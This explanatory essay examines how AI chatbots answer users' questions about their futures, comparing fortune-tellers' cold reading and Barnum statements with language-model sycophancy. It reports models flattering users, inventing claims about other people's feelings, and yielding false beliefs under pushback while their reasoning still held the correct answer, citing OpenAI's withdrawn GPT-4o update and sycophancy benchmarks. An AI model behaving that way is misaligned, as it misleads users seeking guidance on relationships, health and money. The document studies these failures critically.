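# How AI assistants should answer when users ask for predictions about their own lives

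## What people ask chatbots about their future, and what Barnum statements and cold reading are

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek whether a relationship will resume, whether an illness will get worse, or whether they will ever have money. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of text, so they can answer fluently whether or not they have any basis for a prediction. Fortune-tellers have long done much the same, and psychologists have studied how they satisfy their clients. That research helps explain what goes wrong in chatbots' answers, and ordinary forecasting offers a better way to answer.

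A user might ask a chatbot, "Will my ex come back?" It might reply, "What you two had was real, and part of him still thinks about it. You love deeply, sometimes more than people deserve. He may need time, but what is meant for you will find its way back." Or it might reply, "Probably not. Of 100 people whose partner left after two years together and has been silent for three months, I'd expect about 15 to be back together within a year. That is a rough figure, because I know little about the two of you. If he suggests meeting, the odds improve." Both replies, including the figure of 15, are invented.

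The vague reply would suit almost anyone who asked, and no event could show it to be wrong, because if the ex stays away, the user can still conclude that he needs more time or was not meant for her. It also describes what the ex is thinking, which the model has no information about. The specific reply is much less pleasant to read, but it names an outcome, a deadline and a probability. In a year the user will know whether the couple reunited, and someone who collected several hundred such replies could check whether about 15 in 100 couples did.

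### Six terms

- A Barnum statement is a description or prediction that sounds personal but is true of most people. "You love deeply, sometimes more than people deserve" is one. The Barnum effect is people's tendency to rate such statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular; it also bears the name of Bertram Forer, who demonstrated it on a class of students in the 1940s.
- Cold reading means seeming to know a stranger by making likely guesses, watching the reactions and building on the hits. A palmist mentions "a worry about someone close", sees the client's face change, and goes on to talk about family.
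- Hot reading means seeming to divine facts that the reader in fact obtained beforehand. A medium looks through a client's holiday photographs online and then "senses" a recent journey over water.
- A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of people over a defined time. If 15 of every 100 separated couples reunite within a year, the base rate is 15%.
- A reference class is the group of similar people or cases from which a base rate comes. "People whose partner left after two years and has been silent for three months" is one; "everyone who has ever had a break-up" is a wider one, and its base rate may be quite different.
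- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions, the event should happen on about seventy of them.

### How a cold reading proceeds

The classic account of cold reading comes from Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had read palms for money as a teenager. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) described how a reader opens with memorised general statements that would fit nearly any client, perhaps with one version for young women and another for pensioners. The reader assumes that people are more alike than they think, and that most clients want someone to listen to a problem with love, money or health.

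The cold reader then makes a likely guess from the client's age, clothes, hands and manner of speech. Hyman retold a magician's story from the 1930s in which a woman of around thirty visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind advertised for foot trouble. The reader inferred that she was a recent widow, once comfortable and now poor, who had taken a job that kept her on her feet. He supposed that a man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. He was right, and he told her to marry without delay, which was what she had come to hear. The anecdote shows the method at its best but doesn't show how often it fails. Hyman also advised cold readers to study polls and statistical abstracts so they could guess a client's likely opinions and worries from her age, schooling and home town. A good cold reader therefore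 works from base rates, as an honest forecaster does, but presents the result as insight into one person.

The reader states the guess in broad terms and watches the reaction, then drops the guess if it misses or adds detail if it hits. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an overview by Chris Roe, compares the process to a tree in which each reaction selects a branch and the client tends to remember only the twig at the end. If reactions are not enough, the reader can fish by phrasing a statement as a question, letting the client answer it, and presenting the answer some minutes later as his own discovery. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client did three quarters of the talking but afterwards insisted that she had not spoken a word.

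All of this depends on the client supplying the meaning. Hyman thought the reader's most crucial step was to recruit the client at the outset, by warning her that the messages may be unclear and asking her to fit them to her own life. She then searches her memory for something that matches, and later recalls the match as though the reader had said it. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Hyman cited, people described a serious problem to a supposed counsellor in the next room and asked him yes-or-no questions about it. His answers came from a table of random numbers and so required no skill, yet the typical participant felt sure that he understood the problem and was giving sound advice. The Psi Encyclopedia reports little evidence from studies of actual psychic readings for the popular claim that clients remember the hits and forget the misses.

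Cold reading doesn't require an intention to deceive. Hyman himself came to believe in palmistry because his clients kept confirming what he told them, until a colleague suggested that he tell a few of them the opposite of what their lines indicated. The clients accepted those readings just as readily. Hyman also described a computer program as "a primitive cold reader". The program, "Doctor", was written in the 1960s by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and turned whatever a person typed into a question or a stock phrase. Some people refused to believe that no human was at the other end. A present-day chatbot cannot see what a user is wearing, but it hardly needs to, because users type out the history of the relationship themselves.

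### What people ask

The most detailed evidence on fortune-telling with language models comes from China, where it became popular in early 2025 along with DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about DeepSeek divination from the social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), and interviewed 26 users and 6 professional diviners. The largest topic, with 6,307 entries, was general fortune readings, usually based on the date and hour of birth. Love and marriage had 3,411 entries; jobs, study and exams had 3,195; lucky moments for prize draws in video games had 1,470; and health, pregnancy and periods had 910. People asked whether an ex would get in touch, whether they would pass the postgraduate entrance exam, and at what hour to send a job application.

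Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, coded 1,045 posts by hand, 859 from RedNote and 186 from the microblogging site Weibo, and interviewed 20 users. Romance came up in 27% of the posts, careers in 23%, general fortune in 16%, academic study in 11%, wealth in 10% and health in under 5%. Love and work are the most common specific topics in both studies, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of the posts in both come from RedNote.

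According to Li and colleagues, people ask chatbots about their future out of curiosity, fed by posts that offer ready-made prompts to copy, or out of anxiety over an exam, a relationship or a change of job, and often for both reasons. One student preparing for the entrance exam said that the readings calmed her although she did not believe them. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed also wanted emotional support more than accurate prediction. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 users and followed 1,842 community posts. They found that people seeking comfort accepted the readings readily, while those with a major decision to make were more careful. A 52-year-old business owner told them that he has the chatbot repeat a disappointing reading "again and again until I'm happy with it". Some Xiaohongshu users repeat their questions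 to test the chatbot. They complained of getting three different answers in three tries, and trusted it less as a result.

Two of these studies counted expressions of belief and doubt, and their results differ. In the Xiaohongshu data, about 43% of posts and comments expressed belief in the readings and about 18% expressed disbelief; the rest were neutral or unclear. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the posts and comments, agreeing moderately to substantially with human coders on a sample. Lin and colleagues, who gave doubt its own category, counted 28% of posts as trusting, 36% as sceptical and 6% as openly distrustful. Many of the sceptics suspected the chatbot of saying nice things on purpose. When the study's 20 interviewees tried a reading, 17 also noticed that the model tailored its answers to their tone and hopes. Two of them welcomed this because it gave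 them confidence, and two others would have preferred a neutral tone.

Users who believed the predictions often had little evidence for them. One woman told Li and colleagues that DeepSeek was "incredibly accurate" because it had nearly always been right about whether her boyfriend, a careless driver abroad, would get a traffic ticket that day. Sometimes it replied that he was fine, sometimes that the police had seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and sometimes that a ticket was certain. But even careless drivers get no ticket on most days, so someone who predicted "no ticket" every morning would also have been right nearly every time. DeepSeek's record is impressive only if it was more accurate than that. Failures were clear when the model had given a date, as when a user pointed out on 8 April that the job offer it had predicted by 7 April had not arrived.

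The readings seldom changed what people decided. In Lin and colleagues' trial, participants rated their confidence in an outcome, or their likelihood of taking a decision, before and after a reading. The average shift was about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The largest was 30, and five people's ratings did not change. The trial had no comparison group, so some of that shift may be normal variation in answering the same question twice. Outside the trial, participants described changing the timing of their plans more than the plans themselves. One put off resigning, one postponed a competition and one suspended investments. These effects are modest, but someone who stays in a bad job for another year because of a horoscope is still harmed.

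Posts on social media cannot show how common any of this is among ordinary users, because nobody knows how many people asked the same questions and posted nothing, or never thought of asking. People who find divination silly rarely comment on it. A surprisingly accurate prediction makes a better post than a wrong one, and the platform's feed then promotes whatever gets a reaction. Xiaohongshu's users are also mostly young women.

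About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). An earlier Pew survey of 9,593 adults, reported by AP, found that about 3 in 10 consult astrology, tarot cards or fortune-tellers at least once a year, about 2 in 10 mostly for fun and 1 in 10 because they expect insight. Neither survey covered asking chatbots for predictions, so the two figures can't be combined to estimate how many people do it. Researchers writing for Religion News Service described American tarot readers who use AI to interpret their cards, but didn't say how common this is. There is more direct evidence on health. HealthDay (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which one in four adults used AI for information about physical or mental health. Of the recent users, 14% said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, so some people who ask a chatbot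 whether they will get worse cannot ask a doctor instead.

The closest thing to a count of personal questions comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The definition covers "Should I?" questions, so it probably misses many that begin with "Will I?", and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public. Still, health was the largest topic in these private conversations and a very small one in the Chinese public posts about fortunes. Part of the reason must be that different people were asking for different things, but people are also likely to share a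 reading about their love life more willingly than a fear about their health.

### Three standards for an answer

An answer to any of these questions should be honest, calibrated and non-exploitative.

An assistant that answers honestly asserts only what it has grounds for, distinguishes what the user said from what is true of similar people and from guesses, and says when it doesn't know. It would not say "Part of him still thinks about it", because it has no grounds for that claim. Many users want comfort and know that they are getting it. Hyman's golden rule for cold readers was to tell the client what he wants to hear, and he recalled a patient of Freud's who still praised a fortune-teller for promising her twins, though she never had children. But an assistant can comfort users without making false predictions. One person interviewed by Lin and colleagues had consulted a chatbot when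 she was miserable at work. Its suggestion that she treat the office as an "observation game" helped her, and would have helped just as much without any fortune-telling.

A calibrated answer gives probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen. If an assistant tells many people that they have a 15% chance of reuniting with an ex within a year, about 15% of them should do so. An honest answer can still be poorly calibrated, because a model's best estimate can be badly overconfident. One couple's reunion does not refute a 15% forecast, because calibration can only be judged across many forecasts.

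An assistant answers without exploiting the user when it doesn't use their hope, fear or loneliness to gain their belief, money, private details or more of their time, and when it leaves the decision to them. Anthropic similarly lists honesty and respect for the user's autonomy among the marks of good guidance. An answer can meet the other two standards and still fail this one. For example, "About 15%, but tell me his date of birth and I can look deeper" may begin with a sound estimate, but it then uses the user's disappointment to keep them asking, as a paid fortune-telling app might.

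## Why vague and flattering predictions feel accurate

Users who called DeepSeek's readings accurate could not easily compare them with readings written for other people. Psychologists have made that comparison since the 1940s, usually by giving everyone the same text. Nearly all their studies concern descriptions of personality, so they apply more directly to the part of a chatbot's answer that describes the user ("You love deeply") than to its predictions.

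### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a nightclub graphologist who offered to read his handwriting and insisted that the method was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could do equally well blindfolded. His experiment with 39 students in an introductory psychology class supports this claim.

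Forer's students had asked to take his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test that listed hobbies, reading matter, job duties, and secret hopes and ambitions. A week after they filled it in, each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it, but all 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at a news-stand. The class had a quiz that day, which gave him an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw a neighbour's sheet.

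Each student rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality, and then how well the sketch described their own. The sketch's ratings averaged 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. Students also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain. They accepted an average of 10.2, but accepted some statements much more often than others, as these five show.

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
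|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| "You have found it unwise to be too frank in revealing yourself to others." | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| "Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you." | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." | 12 | 9 | 18 |

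The students were probably right about most of these statements. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, for example. But they were wrong to conclude that the test worked. They gave it an average rating of 4.31, slightly higher than the sketch, and only one student rated it below 4. The number of statements a student had accepted made no measurable difference to that rating. The harshest critic accepted 5 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer inferred that once enough statements matched, students approved of the whole sketch and then of the test too. When he finally read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students wanted copies to try on their friends.

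Nobody in the class received a genuine profile, so the experiment can't show whether the students would have rated one higher. Later researchers made that comparison.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the Barnum effect its usual name in 1956, after P. T. Barnum, the circus owner who liked to have something for everybody. According to *Barnum's Ghost Gives an Encore Performance* (2013), Meehl used the name to stigmatise clinical procedures whose descriptions fit the patient only because they are trivial. The criticism applied to qualified psychologists as well as astrologers.

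### Why people accept such descriptions

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews more than three decades of research, most of it on students and most of it modelled on Forer's procedure. There is good evidence that people accept a description more readily if it is general, flattering or supposedly written for them. The evidence is mixed on whether the source's authority matters, and there is little evidence about selective memory.

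People accept some descriptions simply because they are true. Dickson and Kelly objected to colleagues who attributed the whole effect to gullibility, since a person who agrees that she is sometimes self-critical has made no error. A statement can be nearly always true because it is vague, because it covers both possibilities ("generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times"), or because it is typical of the audience, as when a psychologist tells a student that studying isn't always easy. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from statements being true and how much comes from readers supplying their own meaning for vague phrases.

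Harris and Greene tested the effect of generality in 1984 by comparing three kinds of feedback: students' real results on a personality inventory, the reverse of those results, and a Barnum description. Students rated the Barnum description as the most accurate but also the least individual. In *Computer assessment of personality*, participants rated a profile derived from another person's traits as highly as one derived from their own. The researchers attributed this to general gullibility, but if both profiles consisted largely of things that are true of most people, the participants may have been right to accept both. Gullibility does seem to play some part, because Marks and Kammann found that students accepted even specific, inaccurate feedback to a degree, although they didn't rate it very highly.

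Flattery also makes descriptions feel more accurate. In 1955 Sundberg noticed that the descriptions people accepted most readily had about five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, while the least accepted had about two. Later experimenters wrote favourable and unfavourable versions, and all but one of the experiments in the review found that people rated the favourable ones as more accurate. The exception, from 1973, relied on judges who scored participants' comments. When two later teams repeated that experiment but asked participants for ratings directly, participants rated the favourable version as more accurate. Davies (1997), in *Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information*, found the same preference among 71 students.

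The effect of flattery is harder to explain. Changing "People like you" to "People find you difficult" makes the statement less pleasant, but also true of fewer people. Several researchers raised this problem, which means part of the apparent effect of flattery may come from generality.

C. R. Snyder and his colleagues avoided the difficulty in their work on personal tailoring by keeping the text the same. In 1972, Snyder and Larson gave two groups an identical description. One group believed it had been derived specifically for them, and the other believed it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly listed six replications and two studies that found no significant difference but mostly leaned the same way. Davies's experiment also points in this direction, since students rated statements as more accurate when they received them as feedback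 than when they saw them as test items.

Researchers disagree about what the label "for you" does. Greene argued in 1977 that people who believed a Barnum description was unique to them would say so when asked. His students instead called the description accurate and agreed that it would suit any of their classmates equally well. But in other experiments, people who rated the same text for themselves and for people in general thought it truer of themselves. Dickson and Kelly suggested that people can separate accuracy from uniqueness, but may do so only when a researcher's question prompts them. If so, a chatbot user will often miss the difference, because nothing prompts her to ask whether the reply would suit somebody else. The reply also comes with a strong personal label, since it answers her question and repeats her details.

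The status of the person who delivers the description matters less than one might expect. In a 1963 study by Ulrich and colleagues, inexperienced students tested their friends and gave them a Barnum profile. The friends' average rating was 4.05, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment where a psychologist delivered the profile, and the researchers concluded that people accepted both about equally. Snyder and Larson found an average of 4.6 whether a graduate student or a clinical psychologist delivered the profile. In a 1975 study by Orpen and Jamotte, profiles supposedly analysed by a computer and by a psychologist both averaged 3.48, while those from a fellow student averaged 2.37. Dickson and Kelly reported no significant difference, but a gap of 1.1 points would normally be significant with 29 people in each group, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

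In two experiments, people found computer-printed profiles no more convincing than handwritten ones. The effect appears whether a profile supposedly comes from palmistry, tarot cards, handwriting or a standard psychological test, according to a 1991 Center for Inquiry article that cites Dickson and Kelly's review and a 1987 review by Furnham and Schofield. However, people do seem to accept bad news more readily from someone of high status.

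The most familiar explanation is that people remember the predictions that were right and forget the others, but it is also the least tested. Dickson and Kelly listed it only as a subject for future research. In Forer's one test of memory, 32 of his students wrote down the ratings they remembered giving the sketch three weeks earlier. But half of the 16 who had given it a 5 remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. By then they all knew about the trick, and Forer thought they were protecting their pride.

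Selective posting can have much the same effect as selective memory. Lin and colleagues found that 34% of the posts they coded expressed surprise that a prediction had come true, and many of these users took the coincidence as proof. Li and colleagues argue that such posts raise later users' expectations. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether an ex will write this week, it says yes to all of them, and 50 exes write. If half of the 50 users who heard from an ex post about it, and one in a hundred of the other 950 do, readers will see 25 successes and about 10 failures. A prediction that was right 5% of the time will then seem to be right about 70% of the time, even if nobody misremembers anything.

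People may also come to see themselves as the description portrays them. In 1974, Delaney and Woodyard gave participants an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those with the "high" profile then rated themselves higher on these traits in a personality inventory. The experiment didn't show whether their behaviour changed, but it does mean that a user can agree with a reading partly because the reading changed how they see themselves.

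### The MIT experiment on AI predictions

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe invented predictions that supposedly come from AI. The 238 participants, recruited online, gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round game in which they invested $10,000 of pretend money. They expected three personalised predictions about their future investing: one from astrology, one from their personality test and one from an AI model.

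In fact the researchers had prepared the predictions in advance. They randomly assigned half the participants to read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half to read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. Each person received three predictions that made the same claim in much the same words after different openings. The astrology prediction opened with the Moon and Saturn, and the AI prediction with "digital whispers".

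Participants rated the predictions on seven-point scales. The favourable AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity, meaning how convincing and accurate it seemed. This score is a statistical estimate for the study's reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree, and not an average of all participants. The astrological version scored 0.66 lower, and the personality-test version scored about the same as the AI one. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favourable ones, a larger drop than the astrological label produced. That puts the unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Generality may again explain some of the gap between favourable and unfavourable predictions, because more people may think of themselves as rational investors than as impulsive ones.

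The gap between AI and astrology seems to conflict with the older finding that the source hardly matters. This may be because each participant in this experiment rated all three sources in turn, which invites comparison, while participants in most of the older studies heard of only one source.

Analytic thinking did not clearly protect people from believing the predictions. Lee and colleagues measured it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and with questions about whether people enjoy hard thinking. High scorers rated the AI predictions as slightly more valid, though that difference could be chance. Interest in the subject mattered more. Participants rated their interest in their own investing on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with 0.27 points more belief, so the most interested scored about 1.1 points above the least interested. People who ask whether an ex will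 return are presumably very interested in the answer, so they may also be more inclined to believe it.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, which the researchers describe as "rational superstition". The correlation is weak evidence for this interpretation, because participants rated nearly the same text each time. Anyone who thought the text was a fair description under one heading would probably think so under the others.

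Lee's (2024) master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, and the paper count as a single experiment, because Lee adapted one chapter of the thesis from the paper and both studies in the thesis use the same 238 participants. The thesis presents the comparison of favourable and unfavourable predictions as the second of these studies.

### Whether opacity gives chatbots authority

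In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari suggest that people also trust chatbots because nobody can see how they arrive at an answer. Many oracles rely on chance. Someone who consults the Hindu Ram Shalaka puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting rule then leads to a verse of scripture. Some Christians open the Bible at random for guidance. No one can explain how the chance event is connected with the question, so the answer seems to come from a disinterested source beyond human limits. How a chatbot works is unclear even to its designers, and Keane and Tewari argue that this adds to its authority. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, Keane also said that people readily attribute intentions and deep thoughts to anything that uses language.

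Their evidence, mainly from history and anthropology, shows that opacity and authority often occur together, but not whether one causes the other. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some indirect support. Across several studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it and found it more magical, though they didn't think it was more capable. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. However, these studies measured willingness to use AI, and someone can enjoy using a chatbot without believing its predictions. In the MIT experiment, familiarity with AI made no significant difference to belief, although participants rated their own familiarity and weren't tested on it.

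In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a language model labelled either as an AI or as another participant. People asked for a judgement, an interpretation, a decision or wording in 20% of their messages when the model was labelled as an AI, and in 11% when it was labelled as human. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the models labelled as human were also instructed to behave like people. People who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were also more likely to make such requests, though this doesn't show that seeing AI as mysterious has the same effect.

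None of these researchers varied opacity itself. A direct test would give people the same prediction with and without an account of how the model produced it, and compare how much they believed it. Cheng and colleagues also point out that chatbots often adapt to what the person hopes to hear, while a coin or a randomly chosen verse does not, which weakens the comparison with oracles. Keane and Tewari's argument is plausible but so far largely untested.

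### What a user's praise is worth

When a user replies "That's so accurate", the assistant's developers learn very little about whether the reading was accurate. Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect*, a web page on the classroom demonstration, gives the moral as "Self-validation is no validation". To use invented figures, if 85% of users would praise a reading based on real knowledge of them and 80% would praise a generic one, praise is 85/80, or about 1.06, times as likely after the first kind. Someone who had thought the two kinds equally likely should then move from 50% to 51.5% confidence that the reading was based on real knowledge. The true ratio may be lower. Harris and Greene's students rated generic text as more accurate than their real test results, so among people like them, praise would be slight evidence that a reading was generic.

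A user's confirmation is stronger evidence when the claim could easily have been wrong. If a palmist tells a stranger that her sister is called Ruth, and he is right, that is strong evidence that he knows something about her, though he may have looked it up. Researchers can also learn more by asking people to pick their own profile from several than by asking them to rate one. In a 1979 study by Greene and colleagues, students had to choose between their real profile and its opposite. Seniors and graduate students reliably picked the real one, but sophomores did so only in the second of two experiments.

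Praise can also make readings worse. Dickson and Kelly warned that clients may praise a psychologist more for vague, general interpretations than for accurate, specific ones. A psychologist who takes that praise as a guide will gradually give vaguer interpretations, and clients will still be satisfied.

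## How language models come to make unsupported claims about a user

Developers use people's approval to train a language model, which can make its answers vaguer and more pleasing. Training is only part of the explanation. Users supply facts as they talk that make later replies fit them better, models fill gaps with plausible details they have made up, and many chatbots keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next.

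### Training on approval

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It then learns from example questions with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

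A common type of reward model estimates the chance that a person picks the first of two answers as 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose 100 raters compare a vague, comforting reply about an ex with a frank one, and 60 choose the vague reply. The reward model fits these choices best when the vague reply scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher. The score doesn't reflect the vague reply's unsupported claims about the ex's feelings, because the raters couldn't check them. If developers then train the chatbot heavily on this score, it may give the vague reply nearly every time, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred the frank one. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

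In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It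 began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is not known how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

Experiments confirm that people like sycophantic answers, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers, whose rate was 39%. This comparison leaves out most answers, because they neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the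 community had decided that the poster had behaved badly, so the models could err only by siding with the poster.

The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the disapproving one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted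 the model 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

No group talked to a balanced model, so some of these differences may come from the harshness of the disapproving version. Although that version had instructions to call people's behaviour unjustified and immoral, it scored only about 8% lower on quality, so many users might accept a frank but fair answer. In the imagined disputes, a friendly tone did not change how right people felt, which suggests that an assistant can be warm without misleading anyone. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply swayed their judgement just as much. A disclaimer such as "I'm only an AI" may therefore do little good.

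People may also like an answer that harms them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, the conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions, and these users at first rated it positively.

Recent studies cast doubt on the idea that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public chose the more agreeable of two answers in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, both answers were equally agreeable. The gap was slightly larger in the second collection and almost zero in the third, Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. However, when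 Chatbot Arena users had made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, the gap grew to 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. Preference data can therefore teach a model to flatter people about their relationships, but this depends on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. In one test, users described their beliefs and then asked the model to choose between two opinions. Even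 models that had only learned to predict text sided with the user about 72% of the time. Large commercial models may behave differently. Fine-tuning examples can also teach a model people's preference for agreement, especially if other chatbots wrote the examples. Still, removing thumbs-up data from training would probably not eliminate sycophancy.

Measurements from 2026 show the problem persists, especially in personal matters. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, perhaps the category closest to fortune-telling. Another Claude model graded the conversations, so these figures are approximate.

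Comparisons between companies' models are even less certain, because results depend on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of several models on a benchmark about factual agreement, but the least sycophantic on one that measures how far models protect a user's self-image. Tests with neutral wording may also understate sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) found that models respond to signs of confidence, distress or a wish for validation, and people asking about an ex are likely to show all three.

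### Feedback during a conversation

A chatbot's user types out confirmations and corrections, whereas a cold reader has to look for them in a client's face. The model receives the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so it can use everything the user has told it.

Suppose Maya asks whether Tom will come back and gives no other details. The model replies that the two of them have unfinished business and that distance played a part. These claims are general, because most separations leave something unfinished and "distance" can be physical or emotional. Maya answers that Tom moved to Leeds in March, which confirms the model's guess but also supplies the meaning of "distance".

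The model then guesses in more detail that the move put Tom under a strain he couldn't talk about, perhaps because of his family. Maya corrects it, writing that his family is fine but he lost most of his savings. The model drops the family and replies that a man who is ashamed about money often withdraws from the person whose opinion matters most to him. This makes her correction look like the model's own insight, and Maya writes that this is exactly what Tom is like. The model ends by predicting that Tom will get in touch once he is back on his feet, a prediction that can never clearly fail because it has no deadline.

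Maya told the model about the move, its date and the lost savings. The model added, without evidence, that Tom was ashamed, that he valued her opinion and that he would eventually return. Its last reply fits her situation much better than its first, but the prediction has no more support. An honest forecaster could have used the same facts to adjust the estimated chance of a reunion, probably downwards, since living in different cities makes one harder.

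A chatbot can do this without being designed to. A reply that ignored Maya's correction would be a poor continuation of the conversation, and she would like it less. The model should also accept some corrections, such as one about whether Tom has moved, because Maya knows that. But she doesn't know whether he will return, so her insistence alone gives the model little reason to change its forecast.

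In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic thinks pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be empathetic and gets only one side of the story. The company used these patterns to write training scenarios for later models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Other parts of the training changed too, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused the improvement. Anthropic later described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

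Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, studied what happens when a user persists for longer. They had a language model play a user with a firm but false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user kept objecting, with a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. The researchers counted the chatbot as giving way only if it asserted the false belief as true. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, four commercial models did so at these rates:

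| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model that the chatbot didn't answer correctly at the start. Emotional appeals were the simulated user's tactic most strongly associated with a weakening position. When a reply abandoned the correct answer, the model's written reasoning often still contained that answer, where the researchers could read the reasoning. In those cases the model hadn't lost the correct answer or been persuaded by a better argument.

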